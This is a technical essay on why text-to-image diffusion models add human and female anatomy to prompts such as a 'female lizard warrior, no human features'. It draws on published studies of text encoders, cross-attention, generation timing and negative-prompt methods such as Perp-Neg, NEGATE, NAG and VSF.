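Polar bears usually appear with snow, which is a problem if the user asks for one in a desert. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues call this a contextual contradiction. It occurs when a model associates one concept in the prompt with something unmentioned that conflicts with another concept in the prompt.

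Their examples include a dragon blowing water. The model associates dragons with fire, even though dragons and water don't contradict each other. Similarly, a prompt for a butterfly in a bee's hive produces a butterfly on a flower. In the lizard prompt, the model associates "female" with a woman's body, which conflicts with "no human features" and arguably with "lizard" as well.

Huberman and colleagues used attention maps to see where the conflict happens. For "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" influences the area around the hand more than "dart" does, and the woman gets a pen. In the same way, "female" and "lizard" could compete for the area that becomes the chest, though the published examples don't include such a prompt.

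The method for resolving these conflicts uses the order in which a diffusion model builds an image. The early steps fix the layout and large shapes, and the later steps add details but can't undo the layout. The prompt "A howling wolf and a flying bat at midday" produces a night scene because the first few steps establish darkness and a moon. If the prompt for those steps names a dog and a bird instead, the scene is in daylight, and the later steps can still turn the animals into a wolf and a bat.

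A language model, GPT-4o, reads the user's prompt, looks for conflicts and writes up to three prompts for different stages. For a lion doing a handstand, it proposed this schedule:

- Steps 1 to 4: a man doing a handstand in the park
- Steps 5 and 6: a man in a lion costume doing a handstand
- Steps 7 to 50: a lion doing a handstand

GPT-4o also scored the results from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the original prompt, and the researchers multiplied the scores by 20. On 100 especially difficult prompts, FLUX's average rose from 44.3 to 62.13, or from about 2.2 to 3.1 on the five-point scale. Many of the pictures must therefore still have been wrong. On the full set of 500 prompts, which includes many easy ones, FLUX's average rose from 78.85 to 85.10.

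The judge also wrote the stage prompts, which isn't ideal, but people agreed with it. In a study with 61 participants, the new method beat plain FLUX in 81% of comparisons of which picture better matched the prompt. The improvement also supports the explanation, because the model could already draw the unusual scene and a different start was often enough to produce it.

The handstand also shows how easily a human body gets into a picture of an animal. The method deliberately uses a man's body because the training data contains few upside-down lions. An ordinary prompt for a lizard that stands upright and holds a sword may have a similar effect unintentionally, since nearly all the figures in that pose are human.

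### Do the breasts come from women or from drawn lizards?

The audits of training data and the tests of gender bias all concern people, so they don't directly show why a model would give a female lizard breasts. The model may have learned from pictures of women to associate "female" with breasts, then applied this to an animal rarely labeled "female" in its training data. Or the training data may have included many pictures of female lizard people with breasts, which the model copied.

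The evidence about people makes the first explanation plausible but doesn't test it. Even a very strong association between "female" and women might have no effect on a picture of a lizard, if the word "lizard" is enough to rule out a human chest. The leopard prompts that apparently produced women suggest that the animal's name isn't always enough. But artists also draw cat people with human faces, so those pictures fit either explanation.

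Prompts for unusual creatures could help separate the two explanations. Artists have drawn many female dragon people, but surely far fewer female snail warriors. If a model gave breasts to both equally often, it would probably be carrying them over from images of women. If it mostly drew the snails flat-chested, artists' drawings of female creatures would be the better explanation. Each creature would also need the same prompt without "female", because "warrior" alone may bring in a human torso.

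For models trained on public collections, someone could also look up the captions. A few hundred pictures captioned as female lizardfolk or dragonborn would be enough to replace the invented 45 out of 50 with a rough estimate. The captions used to train GPT-Image-2.6 and Google's Gemini image models aren't public, so only the experiment with prompts is possible for those models.

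## How does one word in the prompt change the whole figure?

Training data can link "female" to a woman's body. In a short prompt, that one word can then affect the lizard's chest, face and posture together in two main ways. It can change the embeddings of other words before the drawing starts, and it can pass its own associations to every region of the picture at every step.

### Words that change other words

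A text encoder computes each word's embedding from the word and its context, so "bat" can mean an animal in one prompt and sports equipment in another. In CLIP, the context includes only earlier words. For "a female lizard warrior, no human features", CLIP computes the embedding of "lizard" partly from "female", and the embedding of "warrior" partly from both words.

The same rule weakens the exclusion. "Female", "lizard" and "warrior" all come before "no", so their embeddings are identical to those in a prompt that ends after "warrior". The exclusion can affect only "human", "features" and the special tokens after the prompt (an end marker and padding).

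*A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested how word order affects Stable Diffusion, using 400 prompts such as "a cat and a dog". Only the first animal appeared in 46% of the pictures, and only the second in 20%. Swapping the names gave the advantage to the animal that now came first. About a fifth of the pictures contained a mixture of the two.

The researchers then masked some of the embeddings before the image part of the model received them. When they masked all five words, 96% of the pictures still showed at least one of the animals or a mixture of the two, so the special tokens must contain much of the prompt's meaning. When they masked only one animal's part of the prompt, that animal still left visible traces in about 15% of the pictures if it came first in the prompt and about 7% if it came second.

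The first animal's embedding can't contain information about the second, so that 7% must come from the special tokens or from mistakes by the software that checked the pictures. The higher figure for the first animal suggests that the embedding of "dog" contains some information about the cat when "dog" comes after "cat". But the figure may instead be higher because the special tokens contain more information about whichever animal comes first.

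Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Follow the Flow* that leakage between words is usually too weak to see. They encoded a whole prompt, replaced every embedding except one word's with padding, and generated a picture from what was left. For example, the word "dog" from "a green dog" produced a dog with no green in it. In about 11% of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, the picture made from one also showed the other.

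By analogy, the word "lizard" taken from "a female lizard" might produce an ordinary lizard. The comparison isn't exact, because the main results come from a FLUX model whose T5 encoder uses the words on both sides as context. An AI model also checked the pictures for the other item, and it could easily miss a slightly narrower waist.

Leakage matters more when a word has several meanings. In "a pool by a table", the embedding of "pool" produces a pool table. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts prone to this kind of error and replaced the misread word's embedding with one computed without the misleading context. The error rate fell from 94% to 14% in one version of FLUX and from 79% to 20% in another.

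In one of their examples, "a businesswoman on a runway" produces a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produces an airport. Replacing only the embedding of "runway" puts the businesswoman at the airport. "Lizard" has no second meaning of this kind, but "warrior" fits many different bodies, and "female" could shift its meaning towards a woman in armour.

### How a region draws on the prompt

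Once the encoder has finished, the words reach the picture through cross-attention. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, give the standard formula, which in simplified form is:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

- **Q** contains a list of numbers for each region of the picture, called its query. The model computes it from what the region currently looks like.
- **K** contains a list for each word, called its key, which the model computes from the word's embedding.
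- **QKᵀ** multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of region and word. The ᵀ means that the table of keys is turned on its side so that the lists line up.
- **d** is the length of each query and key. Dividing by its square root keeps long lists from producing very large scores.
- **softmax** turns a region's scores into weights that add up to 1. As in the CLIP example, it divides *e* to the power of each score by the total.
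- **V** contains another list for each word, called its value, which is the information that the word contributes.

Suppose that the prompt is "female lizard, no breasts" and that one region is turning into the chest. The scores below are invented, and they already include the division by √d:

| Word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight | Weight if "breasts" is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
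| no | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| female | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| lizard | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| breasts | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 0 |

The region receives 0.35 of the value of "female", 0.35 of "lizard", 0.21 of "breasts" and 0.08 of "no". No weight can be negative, because *e* to any power is positive. The word "no" therefore can't subtract "breasts" at this step, and the model can at most give "breasts" a weight close to zero. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) gets around this limit by reversing the sign of the values for unwanted words.

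Values can contain negative numbers, so "no" could in principle counteract another word, but it can't target "breasts" in particular. CLIP computes the embedding of "no" using only the text up to that word, so the value of "no" is the same in "female lizard, no breasts" and "female lizard, no hat". An exclusion has to act by changing the embedding of "breasts", through the special tokens, or in later layers that process the mixture.

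If the model ignores "breasts" completely, the remaining weights still have to add up to 1, so the weight of "female" rises from 0.35 to 0.45, as the last column of the table shows. If "female" leads the model to draw breasts, ignoring the forbidden word could make them more likely.

Real models repeat this calculation in many layers, and each layer runs several copies of it, called heads, in parallel. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) explains that the shared attention layers of newer models such as FLUX also update each word's embedding, using the other words and the unfinished picture. This gives "no" more chances to affect other words than in Stable Diffusion's older design, but the weights still can't be negative.

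### How far one word spreads

Tang and colleagues used these weights to map each word's influence on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their method, DAAM, enlarges a word's weights to the size of the picture and adds them up over all heads, layers and steps. For nouns, the maps overlapped fairly well with hand-drawn outlines.

Adjectives affect parts of the image outside the nouns they describe. Across 1,000 prompts, the adjective's map covered about 78% of the noun's area on average, but about 38% of that map lay outside the noun. With "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the shed didn't look clean. Changing "rusty" to "metallic" turned the shed grey, and changing it to "wooden" turned the shed to wood. By the same mechanism, "female" could affect the lizard's face and hips as well as its chest.

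In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took about 73,000 descriptions of people and made three versions of each that differed only in gender, such as "person", "woman" and "man". They generated the images for all three versions from the same random noise. Changing the gender word changed the person, the objects around them and the layout of the picture.

Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared equally often for women and men. The differences were in what the model added on its own. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, bikinis and shawls appeared almost only with women, and suspenders and fedoras only with men. Children also appeared more often with women, and baseball teams with men. If this carries over to animals, "female" will most influence the parts of the lizard that the prompt doesn't describe, such as the chest in "a female lizard warrior."

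Layout is harder to interpret. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the "person" and "woman" versions of a picture scored 0.52 on average for structural similarity, and the "person" and "man" versions 0.54, where 1 means identical structure. Changing any word can rearrange a picture, and Wu and colleagues didn't test a swap unrelated to gender, so the scores don't show how much of the rearrangement is due to gender.

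Wu and colleagues trace the bias to the text encoder, because the embeddings for "person" prompts were already closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman". In version 1.4, the similarities were 0.931 for "man" and 0.909 for "woman". In version 2.0, which has a different encoder, they were 0.982 and 0.980, yet the gap in picture structure was about as large. The difference may start in the encoder, but the image part could be making it larger.

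Both studies used early versions of Stable Diffusion, so they are better evidence of how the effect can work than of how strong it is today. Helbling and colleagues made similar maps for a FLUX model. They compared what each region receives from attention with what a chosen concept receives, instead of using the attention weights. On one set of photographs, these maps overlapped with the real objects by 71%, against 60% for maps made from FLUX's ordinary attention weights. On photographs with several kinds of object, the figures were 51% and 27%.

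Another successor to DAAM, *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026), combines only the maps from the attention heads that respond most to a concept, instead of averaging the maps from all heads.

Helbling and colleagues' method can also map a concept that isn't in the prompt, without changing the picture. So it could map "woman" over a picture of the lizard warrior to show whether the concept covers only the chest or the whole figure. But the published tests measure how well the maps locate objects, not whether adjectives spread as far in FLUX as they did in Stable Diffusion.

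### The body comes before the details

Huberman and colleagues' stage-by-stage prompts worked because the early steps fix the layout. During those steps the grid is almost pure noise, which hides small details, so the network can predict only large shapes and rough positions. Once a pale bulge appears where the chest should be, the most likely picture given that grid has breasts, and later steps sharpen them.

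Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, measured this in three recent open models. After every step, they had the model predict the finished picture in a single jump, then used CLIP to score how well the prediction matched the prompt. The score rose steeply, then began to level off 11% of the way through for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the predictions showed the main layout.

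If those percentages are shares of the total steps, a 50-step run would settle the layout by about step 6, 7 or 11. A four-step model would probably have to settle it in the first step.

CLIP is a crude measure here because it scores the overall match and handles exclusions badly, so a lizard with breasts could score nearly the same as one without. But *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar result with a different method. It examined the numbers inside Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 and found that the layout and the outlines of large objects were stable by 20% to 30% of the way through generation.

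These measurements show when the layout becomes visible, but not whether it can still change afterwards. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested that by intervening inside Stable Diffusion 1.4 at different stages. The rough composition emerged during the first step. Interventions in the middle stages could change the style but did not affect the composition, and late ones changed only small texture details.

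A late change of prompt also has little effect. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added different amounts of noise to a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear, then had the model remove it with either the right caption or a wrong one. At a noise level of 0.1, the result was almost identical with either caption. The caption changed the content while keeping the structure only at levels between 0.73 and 0.93, when most of the picture was noise.

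That is a single example without classifier-free guidance, which would strengthen the prompt's effect, but it agrees with the other results. An exclusion has to work early, while the figure is still a blur. A correction that starts halfway through could probably turn skin into scales or change the colour of the armour, but it would struggle to flatten a chest that the first steps had already shaped.

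Human features don't all form at the same time. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) describes the usual order as objects first, then the relations between them, then their attributes. An upright posture and a large bust are part of the outline and probably form early, while eyelashes and full lips are details that a later correction could still change. None of these studies measured anatomy, so where each feature falls in the order is a guess.

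### Does "female" get too much attention?

A map that shows "female" covering the whole figure only shows that the word's weight is high where the feature appears. It doesn't confirm that the model adds the feature because it gives the word too much weight. To test that, someone has to change the weight and see what happens to the feature.

In the shovel experiment, Tang and colleagues kept the attention maps fixed while they changed the adjective. The shed still changed between "rusty", "metallic" and "wooden", so the difference must have come from the information in the words' embeddings and not from how much weight the model gave them. Similarly, the businesswoman's gender changed the setting through the embedding of "runway", and repairing that embedding was enough to correct the setting even though "businesswoman" stayed in the prompt.

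Wu and colleagues found another sign that attention to the gender word doesn't fully explain the differences between pictures of women and men. They looked at objects outside the areas DAAM linked to words in the prompt, such as trees or crowds in the background, and found that these also differed between the two sets of pictures. Once the person has changed, the model may generate a background to match without drawing on the gender word there.

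Changing attention can still change a picture a great deal. Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *DeLeaker*, studied pictures in which FLUX had mixed up two similar animals, for example by giving a horse some features of a cow. Their method first uses the attention in the early steps to find each animal's region. It then makes three changes:

- It blocks each region from drawing on the other animal's name.
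- It cuts the strongest links between the two regions.
- It strengthens the link between each region and its own animal's name.

People judged that the changes to attention improved 67.8% of the pictures. An automatic judge rated 56% better and 19% worse. Some improvement was likely with any change, because the researchers had chosen only pictures with a visible mix-up. Telling the model in the prompt not to mix the animals made 35% of the pictures better and 29% worse, according to the same automatic judge. The changes to attention did far better, so attention is evidently one of the causes.

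Ventura and colleagues also tried each change separately. Strengthening the animal's own name produced 90% as many major improvements as the full method, while blocking the other animal's name produced 54% as many. This suggests that too little attention to the right word was a bigger problem than too much attention to the wrong one. The two are hard to separate, though, because the attention weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest.

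For the lizard, this would mean strengthening "lizard" in the chest area before trying to weaken "female". But the method depends on the cow and the horse occupying separate regions, and "female" and "lizard" describe the same body. There is no separate region to protect, and blocking "female" everywhere would remove part of what the user asked for.

The same tools could show by which route "female" affects the figure. A researcher could encode "a lizard warrior" separately and use those embeddings of "lizard" and "warrior" in the prompt with "female". If the breasts disappeared, leakage between words would be the cause. If they stayed, the researcher could next try reducing the attention to "female" itself. The special tokens would need the same treatment, since Chen and colleagues showed that these tokens can produce an animal even when every word in the prompt is masked.

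## Does a separate negative prompt remove human features?

A separate negative prompt sometimes works. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, found that an ordinary negative prompt removed the unwanted object from about 63% of pictures. In a harder test by Guo and Du, which involved removing essential parts such as a bicycle's wheels, it succeeded only 30% of the time. Neither test covered a woman's anatomy on an animal. Even if a negative prompt removed that anatomy, it might also remove features that the user wanted.

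### How the subtraction works

Classifier-free guidance needs a model that can predict noise both with and without a prompt. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, explain that developers get one by replacing the caption with an empty text 10% of the time during training. When the model later draws a picture, it makes both predictions at every step from the same noisy grid, and the software exaggerates the difference:

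result = e + w(p − e)

Here p is the prediction with the user's prompt, e is the prediction with an empty prompt, and w is the strength. The obvious way to add a negative prompt is to make a third prediction, n, from the unwanted text and use e + w(p − n). But practitioners noticed that they could simply put n where e had been and get similar results at a slightly different strength. This takes two predictions instead of three, so it became the default in many generators:

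result = n + w(p − n)

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only three, measuring how strongly it points towards a lizard, a human and a female. The following values are invented. The prompt "a female lizard warrior" gives p = (1, 0.6, 0.8). The "human" value is 0.6 because the model associates "female" and "warrior" with people. The negative prompt "breasts, hair, human face" gives n = (0, 1, 0.7). The strength is 7.5, and the prediction for an empty prompt is zero.

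- Without the negative prompt: 7.5 × (1, 0.6, 0.8) = (7.5, 4.5, 6.0)
- With the negative prompt: (0, 1, 0.7) + 7.5 × (1, −0.4, 0.1) = (7.5, −2, 1.45)

The human value drops from 4.5 to −2, so this step steers the picture away from human features. But the female value also drops, from 6.0 to 1.45, although the user asked for a female character. Breasts and a woman's face overlap with "female", so subtracting them also removes the overlap. The shortcut doesn't cause this drop, since the version with three predictions gives (7.5, −3, 0.75), where the female value is even lower.

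The loss may not bother every user. If the model represents a female lizard mostly with breasts and long hair, losing those features produces the plain lizard the user wanted. The negative human value could do more damage, because it pushes the picture away from everything the model associates with people, which may include the upright stance and the hands a warrior needs to hold a sword.

The result also depends on the strength, w. At w = 1 the formula reduces to p, so the negative prompt has no effect. At w = 2.5 the example gives (2.5, 0, 0.95), which removes the human part exactly and keeps twice as much femaleness relative to the lizard part as w = 7.5 does. A user could try lowering the strength, but the picture would probably follow the rest of the prompt less closely.

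### Subtracting only what doesn't overlap

Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, noticed the same problem in real pictures. When a negative prompt mentioned something that the main prompt asked for, such as an armchair, a crown or a horse, the thing disappeared. Their method, Perp-Neg, subtracts only the part of n that is at right angles to p. With the empty-prompt prediction at zero, the formula is:

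result = w₁p − w₂(n − (p·n / |p|²) p)

The example works out as follows:

- **The overlap.** Multiplying p and n number by number and adding the products gives p·n = 0 + 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16.
- **The part of n that lies along p.** The squared length of p is 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2, so this part is 1.16 / 2 = 0.58 times p, or (0.58, 0.35, 0.46).
- **The part at right angles.** Taking that away from n leaves (−0.58, 0.65, 0.24).
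- **The result.** With w₁ = 7.5 and w₂ = 6.5, the formula gives about (11.3, 0.3, 4.5).

These weights make the comparison fair, because the ordinary formula also amounts to 7.5p − 6.5n. Perp-Neg removes almost all of the human part and keeps 4.5 of the original 6.0 for "female".

The formula rearranges to 11.27p − 6.5n. Perp-Neg performs the same subtraction as before, and its gain comes from giving the wanted prompt more weight to make up for the overlap. This also raises the lizard value. The software recalculates the correction at every step, which a user couldn't do by hand.

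Perp-Neg has a drawback in the lizard example because it protects everything in p, including what the user doesn't want. If the word "female" has already added breasts to p, Perp-Neg partly protects them from a negative prompt that names them. It also needs the third prediction that the shortcut avoids.

Armandpour and colleagues tested Perp-Neg on camera angles. They asked Stable Diffusion for side and back views of a panda, a lion and a peacock, put the other views in the negative prompt, and counted the realistic pictures that showed the right view:

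| Method | Side view correct | Back view correct |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 42.0% | 14.6% |
| An older method that subtracts all of n | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Perp-Neg | 73.1% | 40.4% |

Subtracting the whole negative prompt did more harm than good here, because "a panda, front view" describes the panda as well as the view. A female lizard and a human woman overlap similarly. But the test covered only three animals, and the researchers themselves chose which pictures to accept.

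*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* applies the same idea inside the attention layers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. At each layer, it removes only the part of the negative prompt's contribution that is at right angles to the main prompt's. Its 200 test cases involve things that models add without being asked, such as a bathtub in a bathroom. Models add breasts to lizards in the same way. People preferred the method's pictures to the second-best method's by 18.78%. In the published comparisons, ordinary negative prompts and three newer methods often left the unwanted thing in place, and in one scene none of them removed the trees.

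### When a negative prompt takes effect

The arithmetic describes a single step, but generating an image takes many. Ban and colleagues followed negative prompts through 30 steps of Stable Diffusion 2, mapping where each word influenced the image. When the main prompt asked for a woman with glasses, the influence of "glasses" was concentrated on the face within the first four steps. When the same word was used as a negative prompt, its influence didn't reach the face until the eighth step.

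The delay occurs because the model makes the two predictions separately and combines them only in the formula's subtraction. The prediction for "glasses" contains no information about the woman in the main prompt, so it can't apply to her face until a face has started to appear in the noisy grid. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of unwanted objects peaked at about step 5, while unwanted adjectives reached their full influence at about step 10.

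Once the negative prompt acts on the right part of the image, both predictions contain glasses at the same spot, and subtracting one from the other removes them. In the failed cases that Ban and colleagues show, the negative prompt acted on that spot too late, when the object was almost finished.

Using a negative prompt too early can create the object it names. In one example, Stable Diffusion drew glasses when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps, but drew none without a negative prompt. Ban and colleagues explain this using the example of a tower against a plain sky. Subtracting a faint tower shape from the sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding one would. The model then treats the mark as the beginning of a tower. Each prediction closely resembles the one before, so the tower keeps growing after the negative prompt is removed.

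Ban and colleagues therefore tried using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They generated pictures from 1,000 prompts in each of six collections, had GPT-4V name an object in each picture, and then tried to remove it:

| Negative prompt used | Object removed, according to GPT-4V | Object removed, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 63.46% | 80.35% |
| Only at steps 5 to 15 | 54.16% | 65.11% |

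The paper's caption labels these columns the other way round, but its reported ratio between the two methods fits only the order used here. The shorter schedule removed fewer objects but changed the rest of the picture less, and GPT-4V rated its pictures closer to the originals in about 83% of comparisons.

Someone designing a lizard from scratch has no original to preserve and would do better to leave the negative prompt on throughout. Timing is still a problem, because a negative prompt for "breasts" can't act on the chest until one appears in the image, and by then the model has already begun to shape it. Ban and colleagues found that starting the negative prompt after step 11 no longer removed objects at all.

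Other researchers disagree about when to apply a negative prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding What Not to Generate*, used negative prompts only in the first three of 50 steps, because later steps made almost no difference in their experiments. They worked with FLUX.1-dev, a newer model that may settle its layout sooner, and they wanted a correct picture rather than an unchanged background. Both results are consistent with negative prompts having a strong effect in early steps, whether helpful or harmful.

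*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) adjusts the strength of the negative prompt at each step instead of following a fixed schedule. It sets the strength according to an estimate of how strongly the unwanted thing is present, based partly on a prediction of the finished picture. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) deliberately uses the effect that produced the glasses to push a model towards unusual designs.

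### From a sentence to a limit

When a user writes "no human features" in the main prompt, software could turn the exclusion into a negative prompt. Kang and Lin (2026), in *NEGATE*, built a method for video that analyses the grammar of the prompt, finds the words that a "no" or "not" applies to, and turns them into a separate prediction. It then sets a limit on how far the guidance may point towards the forbidden thing:

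n · g ≤ b

Here g is the guidance from the main prompt and b is the limit. The method changes g only if it exceeds b, and then subtracts just enough of n to bring it within the limit.

In the lizard example, g is (7.5, 4.5, 6.0), so n · g = 4.5 + 4.2 = 8.7. With a limit of zero, the method divides 8.7 by the squared length of n, which is 1.49, and subtracts n 5.84 times. The result is close to that of an ordinary negative prompt:

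| Method | Lizard | Human | Female | Female divided by lizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt only | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 7.5 | −2.0 | 1.45 | 0.19 |
| Perp-Neg | 11.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| NEGATE with a limit of zero | 7.5 | −1.3 | 1.9 | 0.26 |

When the main and negative prompts overlap, as they do for a female lizard without a woman's body, a method has to favour one of them. Perp-Neg protects what the main prompt asks for, while NEGATE removes what the negative prompt names.

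NEGATE's limit starts at the level of the first step rather than at zero, so nothing changes at first, and then it tightens slowly. With a starting value of 8.7, the limit would still be about 6.5 halfway through. Kang and Lin do this so that the scene can take shape undisturbed, but a lizard's chest also forms during this period, while the limit is still loose.

They tested the method on Mochi, a video model, with eight kinds of negation. An AI judge counted how often the forbidden thing appeared:

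| Version | Share of videos that broke the prompt |
|---|---|
| Mochi with the negated prompt | 36.25% |
| The same, plus an ordinary negative prompt | 41.75% |
| NEGATE with the limit fixed from the start | 30.25% |
| NEGATE | 23.00% |

The ordinary negative prompt made the results worse, but many of these prompts are poorly suited to it. One asks for "a stage that is not unlit", which has no unwanted object to subtract. Another asks for a person holding a phone but not using it. Most pictures of people using phones also show them holding the phones, so subtracting the use may also remove the holding. This prompt resembles the lizard prompt because the forbidden part is closely tied to something the user wants.

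Fifty people also compared NEGATE with three video models on eight prompts, and 77.5% of their votes went to NEGATE. These votes matter because the AI judge got its description of the forbidden thing from the same software that NEGATE uses to read the prompt, so it couldn't detect when that software misread the prompt. Kang and Lin measured the method only on Mochi and report that other models need adjustments beyond a change in strength.

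### Why fast models often have no negative prompt

Few-step models produce a picture in about one to eight steps. Developers usually make them by distillation, training a model to reproduce in a few steps what a slower one does in many. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) explains that models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell learn to reproduce the slower model's guided output. The exaggeration is already built into p, so these models run without a separate guidance step. This is equivalent to setting w = 1 in the formula, which cancels out n.

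Turning guidance back on doesn't work well in a few-step model. In a slow model, the two predictions differ a little at each step, and dozens of later steps smooth out any errors. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) point out in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that each prediction in a few-step model is already close to a finished picture. The wanted and unwanted text can lead to two quite different pictures, and subtracting one from the other leaves remnants of both.

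*Haste Makes Waste?* measured how far adding a concept to the prompt moves the prediction. The prediction moved 1.2 to 3.9 times as far in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo as in the slower version, and about 2 to 5 times as far in FLUX Schnell. It also moved in a markedly different direction. The gap was widest in the noisiest steps, which decide the layout.

Guo and Du asked the Turbo model for a Canadian winter landscape, put "lake" in the negative prompt and forced guidance on for four steps at a strength of 2.8. The picture still had a lake, and the trees came out in garish colours.

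Chen and colleagues note that FLUX-dev, which they ran for 25 steps, also lacks this kind of guidance, so the problem isn't limited to the fastest models.

### Putting the negative prompt back

Two methods restore negative prompts without retraining the model, and both work inside the attention layers instead of on the finished predictions. Normalized Attention Guidance, or NAG, computes what each region of the picture receives from the main prompt, Z⁺, and what it would receive from the negative prompt, Z⁻. It then exaggerates the difference, much as ordinary guidance does:

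Z = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻)

A large strength φ can produce values unlike any the later layers received in training. NAG therefore scales Z back if it grows too large compared with Z⁺, then blends the result with Z⁺. Without these two steps, quality fell quickly once φ went above 5.

Some of the published examples resemble the lizard problem. In a video of an upright cat painting its self-portrait, the negative prompt includes "human face", and NAG suppresses the facial features the model had added. In another example, the prompt is an elegant dress under the sea and the negative prompt is "woman". As the strength rises, the woman disappears and the dress remains. The model must associate dresses with women at least as strongly as it does lizard warriors, so this result is encouraging. But the developers chose both examples, and they don't report how often such prompts succeed.

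Nearly all the scores that Chen and colleagues report come from one negative prompt, "Low resolution, blurry", so they show whether NAG makes pictures sharper and closer to the main prompt rather than whether it removes human features. On FLUX Schnell, people preferred the pictures made with NAG by a margin of 33.9 percentage points for looks and 25 for matching the prompt. Chen and colleagues also show cases where NAG did not fully suppress something, and very high strengths distorted the picture. NAG made each step take 87% longer on FLUX and 43% longer on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

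Guo and Du designed Value Sign Flip (VSF) to exclude unwanted content from images. It puts the words of both prompts into one attention calculation but reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values.

Suppose that the main prompt is "female lizard" and the negative prompt is "breasts". For the region that is turning into the chest, the invented scores are 2.0 for "female", 2.0 for "lizard" and 1.5 for "breasts". The weights come out at 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, and the region receives:

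0.38 × female + 0.38 × lizard − 0.23 × breasts

In a region that is turning into the tail, "breasts" might score only −1. Its weight would then be 0.02, so VSF would subtract almost nothing. VSF corrects most strongly where the unwanted feature is beginning to appear, while NAG uses the same strength everywhere. VSF also has an adjustable overall strength that multiplies the subtracted part.

In newer models with shared attention layers, the reversed words would also interfere with the main prompt and with each other. To prevent this, VSF keeps a second, unreversed copy of the negative prompt and lets the reversed copy affect only the picture.

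To test the method, Guo and Du had a language model write 200 pairs of prompts in which the unwanted thing is usually an essential part of the wanted one. They made two pictures per pair, and another AI model judged them. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Shows what the prompt asks for | Leaves out the unwanted thing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 0.990 | 0.195 | 0.968 |
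| NAG | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| NAG, adjusted for exclusion | 0.975 | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| VSF, adjusted for quality | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.986 |
| VSF, adjusted for exclusion | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.952 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28-step model | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.956 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Even without a negative prompt, the unwanted thing was missing from 19.5% of the pictures, partly by chance and partly because some main prompts imply its absence with words such as "empty". NAG at its usual settings barely improved on that. The ordinary negative prompt did better, but on a slower model that may have had a different baseline.

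VSF clearly did best in this group, but at its stronger setting about one picture in eight no longer showed what the prompt asked for. A bicycle drawn without wheels can easily become unrecognizable as a bicycle. When Guo and Du used "car" as both the main and the negative prompt, they got an abstract shape that was only partly a car.

People judged a much smaller sample, ten prompts with two pictures each. Like the AI judge, they found that VSF excluded more of the unwanted content, scoring it 0.55 against 0.10 for ordinary NAG. But they rated its quality lower, at 0.823 against 0.895, while the AI judge had rated it slightly higher. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, which introduces a competing method, also reports that VSF often degraded the picture. VSF probably does reduce quality, and the AI judge seems to have missed some of the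 damage.

Guo and Du also compared negative prompts with negated prompts in Qwen-Image. The model left out the unwanted thing in only 19% of pictures when it was in the negative prompt, and in 10% when the prompt stated the exclusion in words. GPT-4o left it out in 70.5%, so a separate negative prompt isn't the only effective way to exclude something.

### A cat without ears

The report about a cat's ears that Unity closed as "By Design" describes the same kind of exclusion. According to the report, the generator ignores any negative prompt, whatever the main prompt, and the cat and its ears are only examples. Unity's only explanation was "As designed."

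If a cat still has ears when "ears" is in the negative prompt, the model might be running without guidance, in which case the field does nothing. The field might also be working as usual but be too weak to remove a part that nearly every cat has. If the tool allows a fixed seed, a user can test this by generating the cat twice from the same seed, with and without "ears" in the negative prompt. Identical pictures would mean that the field has no effect, while different pictures that both show ears would mean that it works but isn't strong enough.

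The same check would help someone generating a lizard. If the picture doesn't change at all, rewording the negative prompt is a waste of time.

### Letting software choose the words

Even when the negative prompt field works, users have to choose what to put in it, and the obvious word doesn't always help. Desai and Vasconcelos asked Stable Diffusion for an airplane standing on a runway, with "flying" as the negative prompt. The model produced a correct picture from one random seed and a wrong one from another.

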